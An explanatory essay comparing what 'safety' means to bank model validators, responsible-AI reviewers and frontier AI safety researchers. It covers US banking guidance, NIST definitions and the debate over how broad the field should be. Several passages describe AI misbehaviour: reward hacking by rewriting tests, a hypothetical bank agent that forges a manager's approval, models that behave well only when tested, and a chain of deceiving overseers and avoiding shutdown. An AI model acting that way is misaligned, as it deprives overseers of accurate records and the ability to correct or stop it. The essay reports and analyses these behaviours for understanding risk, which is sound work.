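# What "safety" means to bank model risk managers, responsible-AI teams and frontier AI researchers

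## Who are the three groups, and what does each do?

Model risk management, responsible AI and frontier AI safety are three professions that check AI systems for the harm they could do. Model risk management (MRM) developed in banks, where staff keep a list of the models used for lending, trading and capital decisions, and test, approve and monitor them. Responsible-AI teams work in companies that sell or use AI, reviewing products for unfairness, privacy breaches, lack of transparency and harm to users. Frontier safety researchers study how to prevent severe harm from frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable that exist. They work in the laboratories that build those models, in government institutes and in nonprofit organisations. All three groups would say they keep AI safe, but they mean different things by "safe".

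### The bank validator

Many of a bank's models are statistical, which means that their weights come from past data. A credit scorecard is a simple example. Suppose a bank estimates *p*, the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = −4 + 2*u* + 0.9*m*

where *u* is the share of the applicant's credit limit already in use and *m* is the number of payments missed in the past year. (The weights here are invented.) Someone who has used half the limit and missed one payment has a *z* of −2.1, and so a *p* of about 11%. If the bank's cut-off is 8%, it turns that person down. Model risk is the chance of harm from such decisions when the model is wrong or wrongly used. The weights might come from boom years in which few people defaulted, or a manager might apply a credit card formula to small-business loans.

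A validator looks for these faults independently of the people who built the model. Brown, McGourty and Schuermann (2015), in *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis*, say that validating one model takes four to eight weeks. JPMorgan Chase's *Risk Management*, an advertisement for a validator in New Jersey, gives a fair picture of the work. The validator judges whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, whether its inputs are reliable, and whether the developers tested it enough and coded it correctly, then runs new tests and builds benchmarks to compare it with. For derivatives models, as in JPMorgan Chase's *Model Risk Quant*, the validator also works closely with the developers and the trading desk. The validator then writes a report. A validator at the Dutch bank ING, whom the student association FAECTOR interviewed for *Into the Business* (2019), enjoyed finding improvements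 but disliked the disputes that followed, because developers may resist a change that makes a lot of work for them.

Banks organise this work in three lines of defence. In the scorecard example, the first line is the lending department, which builds and uses the scorecard and owns the risk. The second is the MRM unit, which validates the scorecard and can object to it. The third is internal audit, which checks that the validation took place and followed the bank's policy. Osterrieder (2025) writes in course slides on model governance that builders cannot validate their own models, and that validators report to the risk function instead of the business. In practice, 89% of institutions in a survey by the financial industry association ProSight (2026) placed MRM under an independent control group.

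### How US regulators shaped the bank job

In 1996 international bank regulators began to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. The rule did not contain the words "model risk". Two years later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed, partly because it relied on the kind of assumptions that validators now challenge. Brown and colleagues describe a typical trade in which the fund bought corporate bonds and bet against US Treasuries as a hedge. The position's monthly volatility was 8.1% with an assumed correlation of about 96% between the two. At 85% it would have been 19.2%, and the actual correlation had been as low as 75% six years earlier.

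Some banks had set up independent validation units by then. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, made independent validation an expectation in its bulletin *Risk Modeling* (2000). The bulletin described three procedures: having independent experts review the model's logic, comparing the model with other models, and comparing its predictions with what later happened. MRM staff call the third procedure "outcomes analysis". The OCC wanted validation because it had seen bankers rely on wrong estimates at serious cost, and many more escape large losses by luck.

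The bulletin did not prevent the failures of 2007–09. Banks were then packaging loans into securities and selling them in slices, each of which absorbed losses only within a set band. In one subprime mortgage security that Brown and colleagues describe, a slice was 0.7 percentage points wide, so anyone rating it had to assume that a model could predict losses on a pool of risky mortgages almost exactly. The standard formula for such products, the Gaussian copula, held the correlation between defaults constant. Specialists knew that this was a weakness, but banks used the formula widely without proper controls. Some banks also underestimated how much capital they needed. Of 16 institutions that had published such estimates, a quarter later lost at least one and a half times the estimated amount in a year.

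After the crisis, regulators widened their attention from validation to the whole life of a model. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covered development, use, monitoring and governance. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to force changes. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Before the guidance, a bank would have "a handful of validators", and traders often controlled the models they used, according to *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, an editorial from about 2016 on the trade site Risk.net. Under the guidance, teams grew tenfold, and the number of validations at some large banks rose from as many as 100 a year to nearly 300.

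On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, which had been in place for fifteen years, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and outcomes analysis but loosens much else. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from its scope. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, in *Model Risk Management* (2026). How far banks will use the new freedom is unclear, since ProSight gathered its answers before April, under the old rules.

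### The responsible-AI reviewer

Responsible-AI work has no single rulebook like SR 11-7, and the job varies a good deal between companies. A typical review begins when a product team proposes something, such as software that ranks job applications. The reviewer finds out what the system does, whose data it uses and who would suffer from its mistakes. The reviewer then tests whether the software rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and checks whether rejected applicants can find out why and reach a person who can change the result. Over the week the reviewer will probably also talk to lawyers, privacy staff and engineers, and may finish by approving the product on conditions, such as a clearer notice to applicants or a second test after launch. In another week, the reviewer might examine a customer chatbot that gives bad advice to people in distress. The reviewer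 is usually thinking of people outside the company, who often never chose to deal with the software.

The field took shape in the 2010s, when researchers and journalists began to measure how automated decisions treated different groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had marked Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. Two years later the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Its error rate reached almost 35% for darker-skinned women but stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men.

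Companies responded by publishing principles. Google issued its own in June 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon drone project, and Microsoft adopted a list the same year that included fairness, transparency and accountability. Many review teams began as a way to apply these principles to products. Researchers also gained their own conferences in 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, counted 1,770 papers at the two main AI ethics conferences between that year and July 2025.

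### The frontier safety researcher

Frontier researchers mostly study large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude. A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word, then train it further to follow instructions. Many researchers now also study agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. Given a customer's complaint, an agent might look up the order, decide that the customer deserves a refund and send the money.

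A central concern for frontier AI researchers is alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the model learns to rewrite the tests. The model is misaligned because it earns the reward without doing what the developers wanted. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), which applies SR 11-7 to generative AI, uses "misaligned" differently. There it describes an answer that is complete and correct but breaks the conventions of acceptable language, which a frontier researcher would consider a problem of tone.

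At a nonprofit evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research, a researcher may spend a week on a single evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To test whether a model can break into a computer network unaided, the researcher builds a practice network, gives the model tools and runs it many times. The researcher then spends a long time reading through the records of those runs, because an attempt may have failed due to a broken tool rather than the model's limits. Staff at a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute do similar tests and also advise officials. Researchers inside an AI laboratory can often study a model before release, and may do work quite different from testing, such as interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent.

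Frontier AI safety research began with arguments about machines that did not yet exist. The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought concern about such machines to a wide audience in 2014. Small institutes formed around these ideas, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. The work became more experimental after 2016, when researchers from Google, OpenAI and several universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of faults that engineers could study in existing systems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of organisations and staff, shows slow growth from 2010 to 2020 and a rapid rise afterwards. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and METR, Apollo Research and the UK's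 AI safety institute in 2023.

AI safety researchers still publish much as they did in that early period. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone, and had to assemble much of their sample from the websites of individual researchers and of 35 laboratories and research groups. New findings often appear first in preprints and blog posts. This would seem strange to a bank validator, who must leave a record that an auditor can follow.

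### Two meanings of "model"

The three groups also disagree about what they are checking. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The narrower 2026 definition covers only complex methods, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that just follows fixed rules. Under both, good development begins with a statement of purpose, which gives validators a specific use to validate the model for. The scorecard above estimates default among credit card applicants, and a bank should review it again before using it for anything else.

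A frontier laboratory's model has no single defined purpose. The same system can summarise a contract, write software, comfort a lonely teenager or explain a virus, and its developers learn of many uses only after customers have found them. Nobody can validate it for a particular purpose, as a bank does with its models, so frontier researchers instead ask what it can do and how it tends to behave.

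Banks that buy these systems have to reconcile the two meanings of safety. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, which surveys European banks, describes one solution, which is to approve each use separately. A single language model may then need one approval for drafting emails and a much stricter one for advising customers. Another is to decide that the system is not a model. Citi advertises for validators in an "AI Non Model Risk Review Team", and in ProSight's survey the share of institutions recording AI systems separately from other models rose from 14% in 2025 to 59% in 2026.

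There is a case for either label. A language model's output is usually text, which is hardly a quantitative estimate, but the model produces that text by calculating a probability for every possible next fragment. The choice matters because a validator reviews whatever a bank calls a "model". The Risk.net editorial complained that some banks were avoiding validation well before chatbots arrived by calling their models something else.

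### How large the groups are, and where they overlap

The best figures for MRM describe teams at individual banks. RMA (2024), a risk managers' association, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly in North America. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets had on average 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more. Workloads vary widely between banks. *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a Risk.net study of 44 banks, found that some teams looked after 25 to 74 models, while one very large US bank had at least 2,500.

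Frontier safety is small by comparison. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Five or six of RMA's largest banks would together employ as many validators as the field had technical staff worldwide. The comparison is rough because the safety figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter argued from past revisions that the true number could be 50% higher, or even double. Responsible-AI staff are even harder to count because many have job titles in law, privacy or product policy.

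Any such count has to assign some people to one side when they belong on both. The safety tally includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which are better known for work on the present social effects of AI. Funding also crosses between groups. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. McKinsey wants banks' MRM units to examine bias and fairness, the responsible-AI team's usual subject, although only 6% of the institutions in ProSight's survey use bias or fairness tests to review AI. A quarter of the European banks that McKinsey surveyed already have dedicated teams to validate generative AI and agents, the kind of system that frontier researchers study.

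## What does each group mean by "safety"?

Whether a system counts as safe depends on who needs protection, from what, and how much risk is acceptable. The three groups differ on all this, and frontier researchers also disagree among themselves. The last row of the table gives a definition common in their field that covers only catastrophes.

| | Whom to protect | From what | How much risk to accept |
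|---|---|---|---|
| Bank regulators | The bank and the fund that insures its deposits | Material financial harm | Whatever a prudent banker would take, even if it loses money |
| Responsible-AI teams, using the US standards agency's definition | People, their property and the environment | Danger to life, health, property or surroundings under defined conditions | Each organisation decides, within the law |
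| Frontier researchers, in the narrow sense | Humanity | Mass death, or permanent loss of control over AI | Very little, with no agreed figure |

### Safety and soundness in banking

In US law, "safety and soundness" describes a bank's condition and conduct. Roughly, a safe and sound bank can absorb its losses, repay its depositors and stay in business. If regulators find an "unsafe or unsound practice", section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets them order the bank to stop, fine it or end its deposit insurance.

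Congress never defined an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Some courts have relied on a 1966 description by John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. He considered a practice unsafe or unsound if it broke "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and could lead to abnormal risk, loss or damage for the institution, its shareholders or the agencies that run the insurance funds. His description leaves out borrowers and includes depositors only indirectly, through the insurer that would repay them.

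The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed their own definition of "unsafe or unsound practices" in October 2025. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September and took effect on 2 November. It is the first binding regulatory definition of the term, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The Federal Reserve did not join, but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

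Under the rule, an unsafe or unsound practice must depart from prudent standards. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or be likely to create a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays insured depositors when a bank fails. Financial harm can affect the bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, access to cash or exposure to market movements.

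Banks make money by taking risks, so a loss does not by itself make a practice unsafe. The harm must be "likely", which OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) says means more than "merely possible", but the agencies refused to attach a percentage or a deadline. Horne's older test referred to "possible consequences", so the new one tolerates more risk. Critics of the proposal objected that regulators who wait until harm is likely will often act too late, and that regulators could not act on rare but devastating risks.

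The agencies' answer depends largely on a milder tool, the "matter requiring attention", which obliges a bank to correct a problem. Examiners can issue one when they could reasonably expect material harm under foreseeable conditions, a lower standard than "likely". The agencies think this standard would have covered the weaknesses of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, because examiners could have foreseen in 2022 that interest rates would rise sharply. Their answer is fair for a danger as visible as interest rates, but less convincing for a model fault that nobody has yet thought to look for.

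Other critics complained that the proposal neglected consumers and the wider financial system. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that systemic risk is "a separate concept from safety and soundness". Customers still get some protection, because examiners can also issue a matter requiring attention for a violation of banking law, whether or not the bank loses money. The OCC (2026) has proposed to limit this to "substantive" violations and handle "technical" ones separately, so that examiners concentrate on the violations that most affect a bank or its customers.

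The definition of model risk has narrowed in a similar way. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Their examples were financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, the phrase is "adverse financial consequences". Although the 2011 examples all concerned harm to the bank, a validator could reasonably have counted a wrongly rejected borrower as an adverse consequence too, which is much harder to do under the new wording.

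Validators used to have an indirect reason to think about customers, since a scandal over unfair lending would hurt the bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, and the OCC and FDIC exclude it from their definition unless the bank's finances suffer. Under SR 26-2, a model's importance depends on its purpose and its exposure, which a bank might measure by portfolio size. A model for a small loan programme may therefore be immaterial to the bank even if it matters a great deal to the applicants.

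Validators have little reason to call any model "safe". The 2011 guidance accepted that validation cannot eliminate model risk. It told boards to keep the risk within their tolerance, and suggested managing what remained through monitoring, limits on use and deliberately cautious estimates. At best, a validator concludes that a model is sound enough for a particular use, within stated limits.

### Safety as one trait among several

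Many responsible-AI teams borrow from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST takes its definition of "safe" from an international technical standard. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment".

AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists safety as one of several traits of a trustworthy system, including validity, reliability, security, accountability, transparency, privacy and fairness. Most of what a responsible-AI reviewer checks falls under the other traits. Software that rejects qualified women fails on fairness, for example, and software that reveals medical records fails on privacy. Separate names make conflicts between the traits easier to notice than if they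 were all called "safety". To test whether a lender treats racial groups equally, a reviewer may need data on applicants' race, which takes away some of their privacy.

The phrase "defined conditions" suits a product with a narrow purpose, such as hiring software, because a reviewer can describe the conditions under which an employer will use it. The conditions for a general chatbot are almost endless. The framework also sets no acceptable level of risk, so two organisations could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same product. NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House asked for the removal of references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The definition of "safe" mentions none of these, so the revision seems more likely to affect the passages on fairness.

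Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, would rather drop the word "safety". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), Ng argues that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and that only its applications can be unsafe. The argument fits one of Ng's examples, sexual images made without the subject's consent, where the fault lies with the person who makes them. Ng concedes that an aeroplane is different, because a badly built one may crash even with a skilled pilot. Some AI faults are like the aeroplane's. For example, an agent that learns during training to deceive the people who oversee it will be deceptive even if its user is careful and well-meaning.

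### The broad and narrow senses of "AI safety"

Frontier researchers call their whole field "AI safety", so a dispute about what the term means is also a dispute about whose work belongs in the field. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research is AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. This very broad definition puts work on bias, privacy and misinformation in the same field as work on bioweapons and uncontrollable agents.

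Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition if asked. But researchers often speak as if the field dealt only or mainly with catastrophe. One of the philosophers' examples is a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, in which "The AI Safety Problem" is that advanced AI may threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this narrow definition divides research in the wrong place. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods are much the same whether the harm is large or small. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. A researcher who studies how to filter that text is working on both problems.

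Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the broad definition would do more good, because a field that ranks projects purely by how much harm they prevent should prevent more harm than one that sets some harms aside in advance. One objection is that work on catastrophes would lose out. They reply that this work would keep its priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it does not.

This second argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a broad field would always rank projects correctly. Real funders cannot do that, since they have no reliable figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe and may easily neglect a disaster that has never happened when other harms are in the news. A simple calculation also favours the narrow field. A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, so a frontier researcher may refuse a risk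 that a bank examiner would dismiss as merely possible. But the 1-in-100,000 figure is a guess, and a different guess would give a very different answer.

Even the broad definition leaves out part of what responsible-AI teams do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about legitimate power and about justice for people an AI system has already harmed, because answering them does not necessarily prevent harm. For example, a lender may owe a rejected applicant an explanation even if giving one changes no later decision.

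The two philosophers also reject a definition based on method, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the field that finds and reduces hazards in engineered systems. This definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, as well as proposals to license large models, even though both are established parts of frontier research.

### How the word widened

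Safety engineering is still a useful place to start for understanding how the word has changed. In that field, a safe system has no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare this definition with how people now talk about AI. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that the meanings of words for harm tend to widen over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children. It came to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight.

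Fearnley and Habli find both changes in AI safety. The word now covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction. It also covers less severe harm, such as anxiety or emotional dependence on a chatbot, whereas engineers had worried about death, injury and trauma. They attribute both changes mainly to the technology itself. A chatbot can hold an intimate conversation with a lonely person, which raises a safety question that power station engineers never had to consider.

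This account fits mental wellbeing and injustice better than it fits extinction, which is arguably within the old definition because it is the greatest possible harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that worries about extinction usually come with others that engineers did not consider, such as the loss of human autonomy. But *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces these worries to the early days of cybernetics, and quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. Two traditions probably adopted the same word, rather than the engineers' definition simply being widened to cover both.

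Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the widening is good or bad overall. One advantage is that developers who claim a system is safe must now explain which harms they mean. A disadvantage is that "safety" may come to mean almost nothing. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit stretched the word to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti pointed out that nobody expects the US agency for workplace safety to also prevent discrimination or save the jobs of laid-off workers.

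Each side argues that the other's definition is too convenient for AI companies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a company could boast of its work on distant catastrophes while resisting rules about present harms. Fearnley and Habli cite the opposite worry, that a company could use a loose definition to present ordinary model improvements as progress on safety. Both worries seem plausible, so the risk of abuse is not a good reason to prefer either definition.

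Wang suggests treating "AI safety" as a boundary object, a term that different groups share without agreeing on its exact meaning. Sociologists coined "boundary object" in the 1980s to explain how scientists, amateur collectors and administrators could build a museum collection together while wanting different things from it. Wang's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used "safety" for matters as different as civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons, and the word's vagueness helped people with different worries support the order.

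The same vagueness can hide conflicts. Wang compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which included discrimination among safety problems, with SB 1047, a vetoed California bill about mass casualties and major financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. US banking law gives regulators a formal test for "safety and soundness", so that phrase does not work as a boundary object in this way. A bank examiner and a frontier researcher mean mostly different things by "safe".

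### Official changes of name

Governments have changed their vocabulary as well. Fearnley and Habli report that Britain's AI Safety Institute included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in its list of "safety-relevant properties". In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. "Security" usually implies a human attacker, but the institute still studies misalignment, which can occur without one. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

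An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (November 2026). The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Frontier researchers had reserved "superintelligence" for machines far cleverer than any person, but the administration uses the term for all AI.

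### Four test cases

The differences are easier to see in particular systems. The verdicts below follow from the definitions, and individual practitioners might well disagree with them.

**An accurate credit model that disadvantages a minority.** In an invented example, a bank rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 8%. Half of minority applicants are above that line, compared with 30% of everyone else, and both groups default about as often as the model predicts. A bank validator would probably call the model sound, since its estimates are accurate and the bank is using it as intended. But if the model breaks fair-lending law, examiners can pursue the bank without showing financial harm.

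A responsible-AI reviewer would ask why the groups differ and whether another model could predict as well with a smaller gap. In NIST's terms, the reviewer might call this model unfair, but probably not unsafe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would treat research on the problem as AI safety. A frontier researcher who uses the narrow definition would say the research belongs to another field.

A trading model might hide a 2% chance each year of a loss big enough to close the bank. Insured depositors would get their money back, so most of the loss would fall on shareholders, other creditors and the insurance fund. A validator would consider this a very serious model risk because so much of the bank's money depends on the model.

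It is less certain whether regulators could call its use "unsafe or unsound", even if they agreed it was imprudent. The chance of ruin is 2% over one year, about 18% over ten and just over 50% over 35, and the agencies declined to say what period counts. They could more easily issue a matter requiring attention. A responsible-AI reviewer might notice that NIST's definition of safety includes property, but would probably send the problem to the risk department because no customer is being treated badly. A frontier researcher would see it as an ordinary business failure.

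Suppose a bank uses a chatbot that drafts emails reliably but could also guide someone through making a biological weapon. The validator has no obvious objection, because the bank's own use is harmless and SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, although it still expects banks to choose suitable controls for such tools. In model risk management, "misuse" normally means that the bank applies a model to the wrong task, whereas frontier researchers use the word to mean someone deliberately using a model to hurt others.

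Ng would say that the weapon is an unsafe application of a neutral technology. A responsible-AI reviewer could call the chatbot unsafe because it might endanger life, but only if the "defined conditions" include a malicious user. For a frontier researcher, this is one of the clearest examples of an unsafe model, even if very few users would try this. The chatbot's reliability, which the validator approves of, makes the danger worse because accurate instructions are more dangerous than muddled ones.

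**An agent that finishes its task by deceiving its supervisor.** A bank tells an agent to correct errors in its accounts and to get a manager's approval before moving money. The manager is slow to reply, so the agent writes a false record of approval and finishes the job. Every correction is right, and nobody loses money. A validator who checked only the final accounts would find nothing wrong, but if they also read the agent's records, they would report a broken control, as if an employee had forged a signature. It would still be hard to call this model risk under SR 26-2, which excludes agents and counts only financial harm.

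A responsible-AI reviewer would object to a failure of accountability, because the bank can no longer tell who approved what. The agent may still count as "safe" in NIST's sense, since it has not endangered anyone's life, health or property. A frontier researcher would call the agent misaligned and unsafe, even though it caused no loss. The researcher would worry that an agent that forges an approval to save time might also forge one for a wrong payment, leaving the manager with no accurate record to check.

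## What does each group expect to go wrong?

A threat model describes what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and who would be harmed. Bank validators mostly expect mistakes. Responsible-AI reviewers also look for harm from systems that contain no mistakes. Frontier researchers worry about people misusing a model and about models acting against their developers' wishes.

### From a wrong assumption to a loss

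Every bank model simplifies the world, and its developers have to assume that what they leave out matters little. Suppose a bank builds a mortgage model using data from ten years in which house prices rose. From this data, the bank estimates that a borrower who stops paying will cost it almost nothing, because it can sell the house. It therefore lends more. When prices fall, the sales no longer cover the loans, and the bank loses money.

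Bad data can start the same chain of events. So can using a good model in the wrong setting, which the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 also treats as a risk. For example, the mortgage model might work well for family homes but fail for holiday flats.

Several models may also share one flaw, which bankers call aggregate risk. If five models each have a 5% chance a year of costing the bank $100m, the expected loss is $25m a year whether or not their faults have a common cause. But the chance of losing $500m in a single year is about 1 in 3.2 million (0.05⁵) if the faults are independent, and 5% if all five models rely on the same house-price forecast and fail only when it is wrong. A validator who looked at the models one at a time might approve all five without noticing that they share a forecast.

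Firms can also share a flaw. In August 2007, one or more large funds that traded shares by formula had to sell quickly. Their sales moved prices against funds with similar portfolios, which lost money despite having no formal connection to the sellers. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, treat this as a precedent for AI agents that learn from the same public data. In their simulation of two trading agents, crowding raised the risk of joint losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. Because the data were synthetic, the simulation illustrates how crowding works but does not measure the size of its effect in real markets.

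European regulators likewise worry that banks relying on similar models may all react in the same way. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. A validator at one bank can do little about this risk, because it depends on which models other banks use.

### Harm from a system that works

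A responsible-AI reviewer may be concerned about a model even if it predicts well. For example, a lender may leave race out of its data, but an applicant's postcode and length of credit history are correlated with race and also help predict default. The model learns to use them, and the lender rejects more people from one group. Aldridge and Krawciw credit this account to Barocas and Selbst (2016).

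Two 2022 studies they cite suggest that the problem is real, but how serious it looks depends on what the algorithm is compared with. Fuster and colleagues found that replacing a traditional mortgage model with machine learning widened the gaps between racial groups, mainly because the more flexible model found patterns that the older one missed. Bartlett and colleagues found that algorithmic lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than others, but by a smaller margin than traditional lenders did, so a lender that switched to an algorithm could reduce unfair treatment without eliminating it.

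The harm may also come from what the designers chose to count. Suppose a bank blocks payments that look fraudulent. If a missed fraud costs it *m* and wrongly blocking an honest payment costs it *c*, blocking saves money on average whenever the chance of fraud is above

*c* / (*c* + *m*)

With invented costs of $500 for a missed fraud and $5 for a false alarm, the bank should block any payment with more than about a 1% chance of fraud. But a false alarm may also cost the customer $45, perhaps in a late rent fee. Including that raises the cost of a false alarm to $50 and the threshold to about 9%. Blocking payments between the two thresholds saves the bank money but causes a net loss once the customer's costs are counted. If migrants who send money home often score in that range, they will face many of the false alarms, even though the model has no data on nationality. Aldridge and Krawciw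 want firms to review these costs, and their effect on different groups, before deploying a fraud model.

Other harms fall on individual users. In one of Aldridge and Krawciw's cases, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. That chatbot had made a plain error, but a chatbot can also do harm while behaving as its designers intended. If they rewarded long conversations, for example, a lonely user might come to depend on it.

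### Misuse and misalignment

As frontier researchers use the term, misuse starts with someone who wants to cause harm but lacks the skill. A capable model's safeguards fail to block that person's request and the model supplies the skill, so one person can do what once took a team of experts.

Banks can be the victims of attacks that use AI. In April 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of leading banks to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model. Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes the meeting as a warning that models able to find and exploit software weaknesses could threaten core financial infrastructure. A bank's list of its own models is little help against such attacks, because the attacker may use a model the bank never bought.

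Misalignment can begin in training, for example when a model learns to rewrite the tests its code is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that most measurable rewards can in principle be hacked, and argue that a financial firm should review an agent's reward as strictly as any other risk policy. If nobody catches this in testing, the model may take similar shortcuts once a customer gives it access to real systems.

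*AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) describes how an agent in a bank could take an unexpected step towards its assigned goal and open up a weakness that staff struggle to spot. The problem could then compound while the agent carries on working.

Many frontier researchers fear a longer version of this chain, in which a far more capable model might treat human oversight as an obstacle, hide what it was doing, and gain so much access that people could no longer switch it off. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, and each step needs its own argument. For example, cheating on a coding test does not show that a model would try to avoid being switched off.

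### Passive and adversarial models

A conventional bank model, such as a credit scorecard, may be badly wrong, but it gives the same answer whether or not it is being tested and does nothing to stop a validator from finding the fault, so ordinary testing works well. If the model goes wrong in 1% of cases, a validator who checks 300 random cases has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Frontier researchers ask what happens if the system works against the people checking it. If a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, even 3,000 tests without a failure are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

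Alexander Sokol, founder of the risk technology company CompatibL, thinks banks should be as suspicious of frontier models as they already are of rogue traders, fraudsters and hackers. At Risk Live Europe in London on 30 June 2026, he proposed that banks recognise "adversarial model risk". Energy Risk's *Treat AI models as would-be hackers, says quant* explains that the adversary here is the model itself, which may lie, conceal what it does and obstruct attempts to police it.

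Like a rogue trader, an AI agent may have legitimate access to the bank's systems and information about its controls. But a bank deters traders partly by threatening their pay, careers and liberty, and these threats have no obvious equivalent for software. A bank may also run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same tendency, which would create aggregate risk as well as adversarial risk.

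*Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust* (Mannix, 2026) also recommends a more adversarial approach, but for the milder reason that generative AI is so uncertain. A risk manager could accept that reason without believing that any model deceives people on purpose.

Byrd (2025) argues that the main weakness of existing frameworks is that they assume algorithms are fixed, well specified and validated only once, whereas language models and groups of trading agents change and influence one another. This criticism is a little unfair to US bank regulators, who have asked for ongoing monitoring since 2011. But that monitoring mainly checks for a decline in performance, so it could miss a deceptive model that performs very well.

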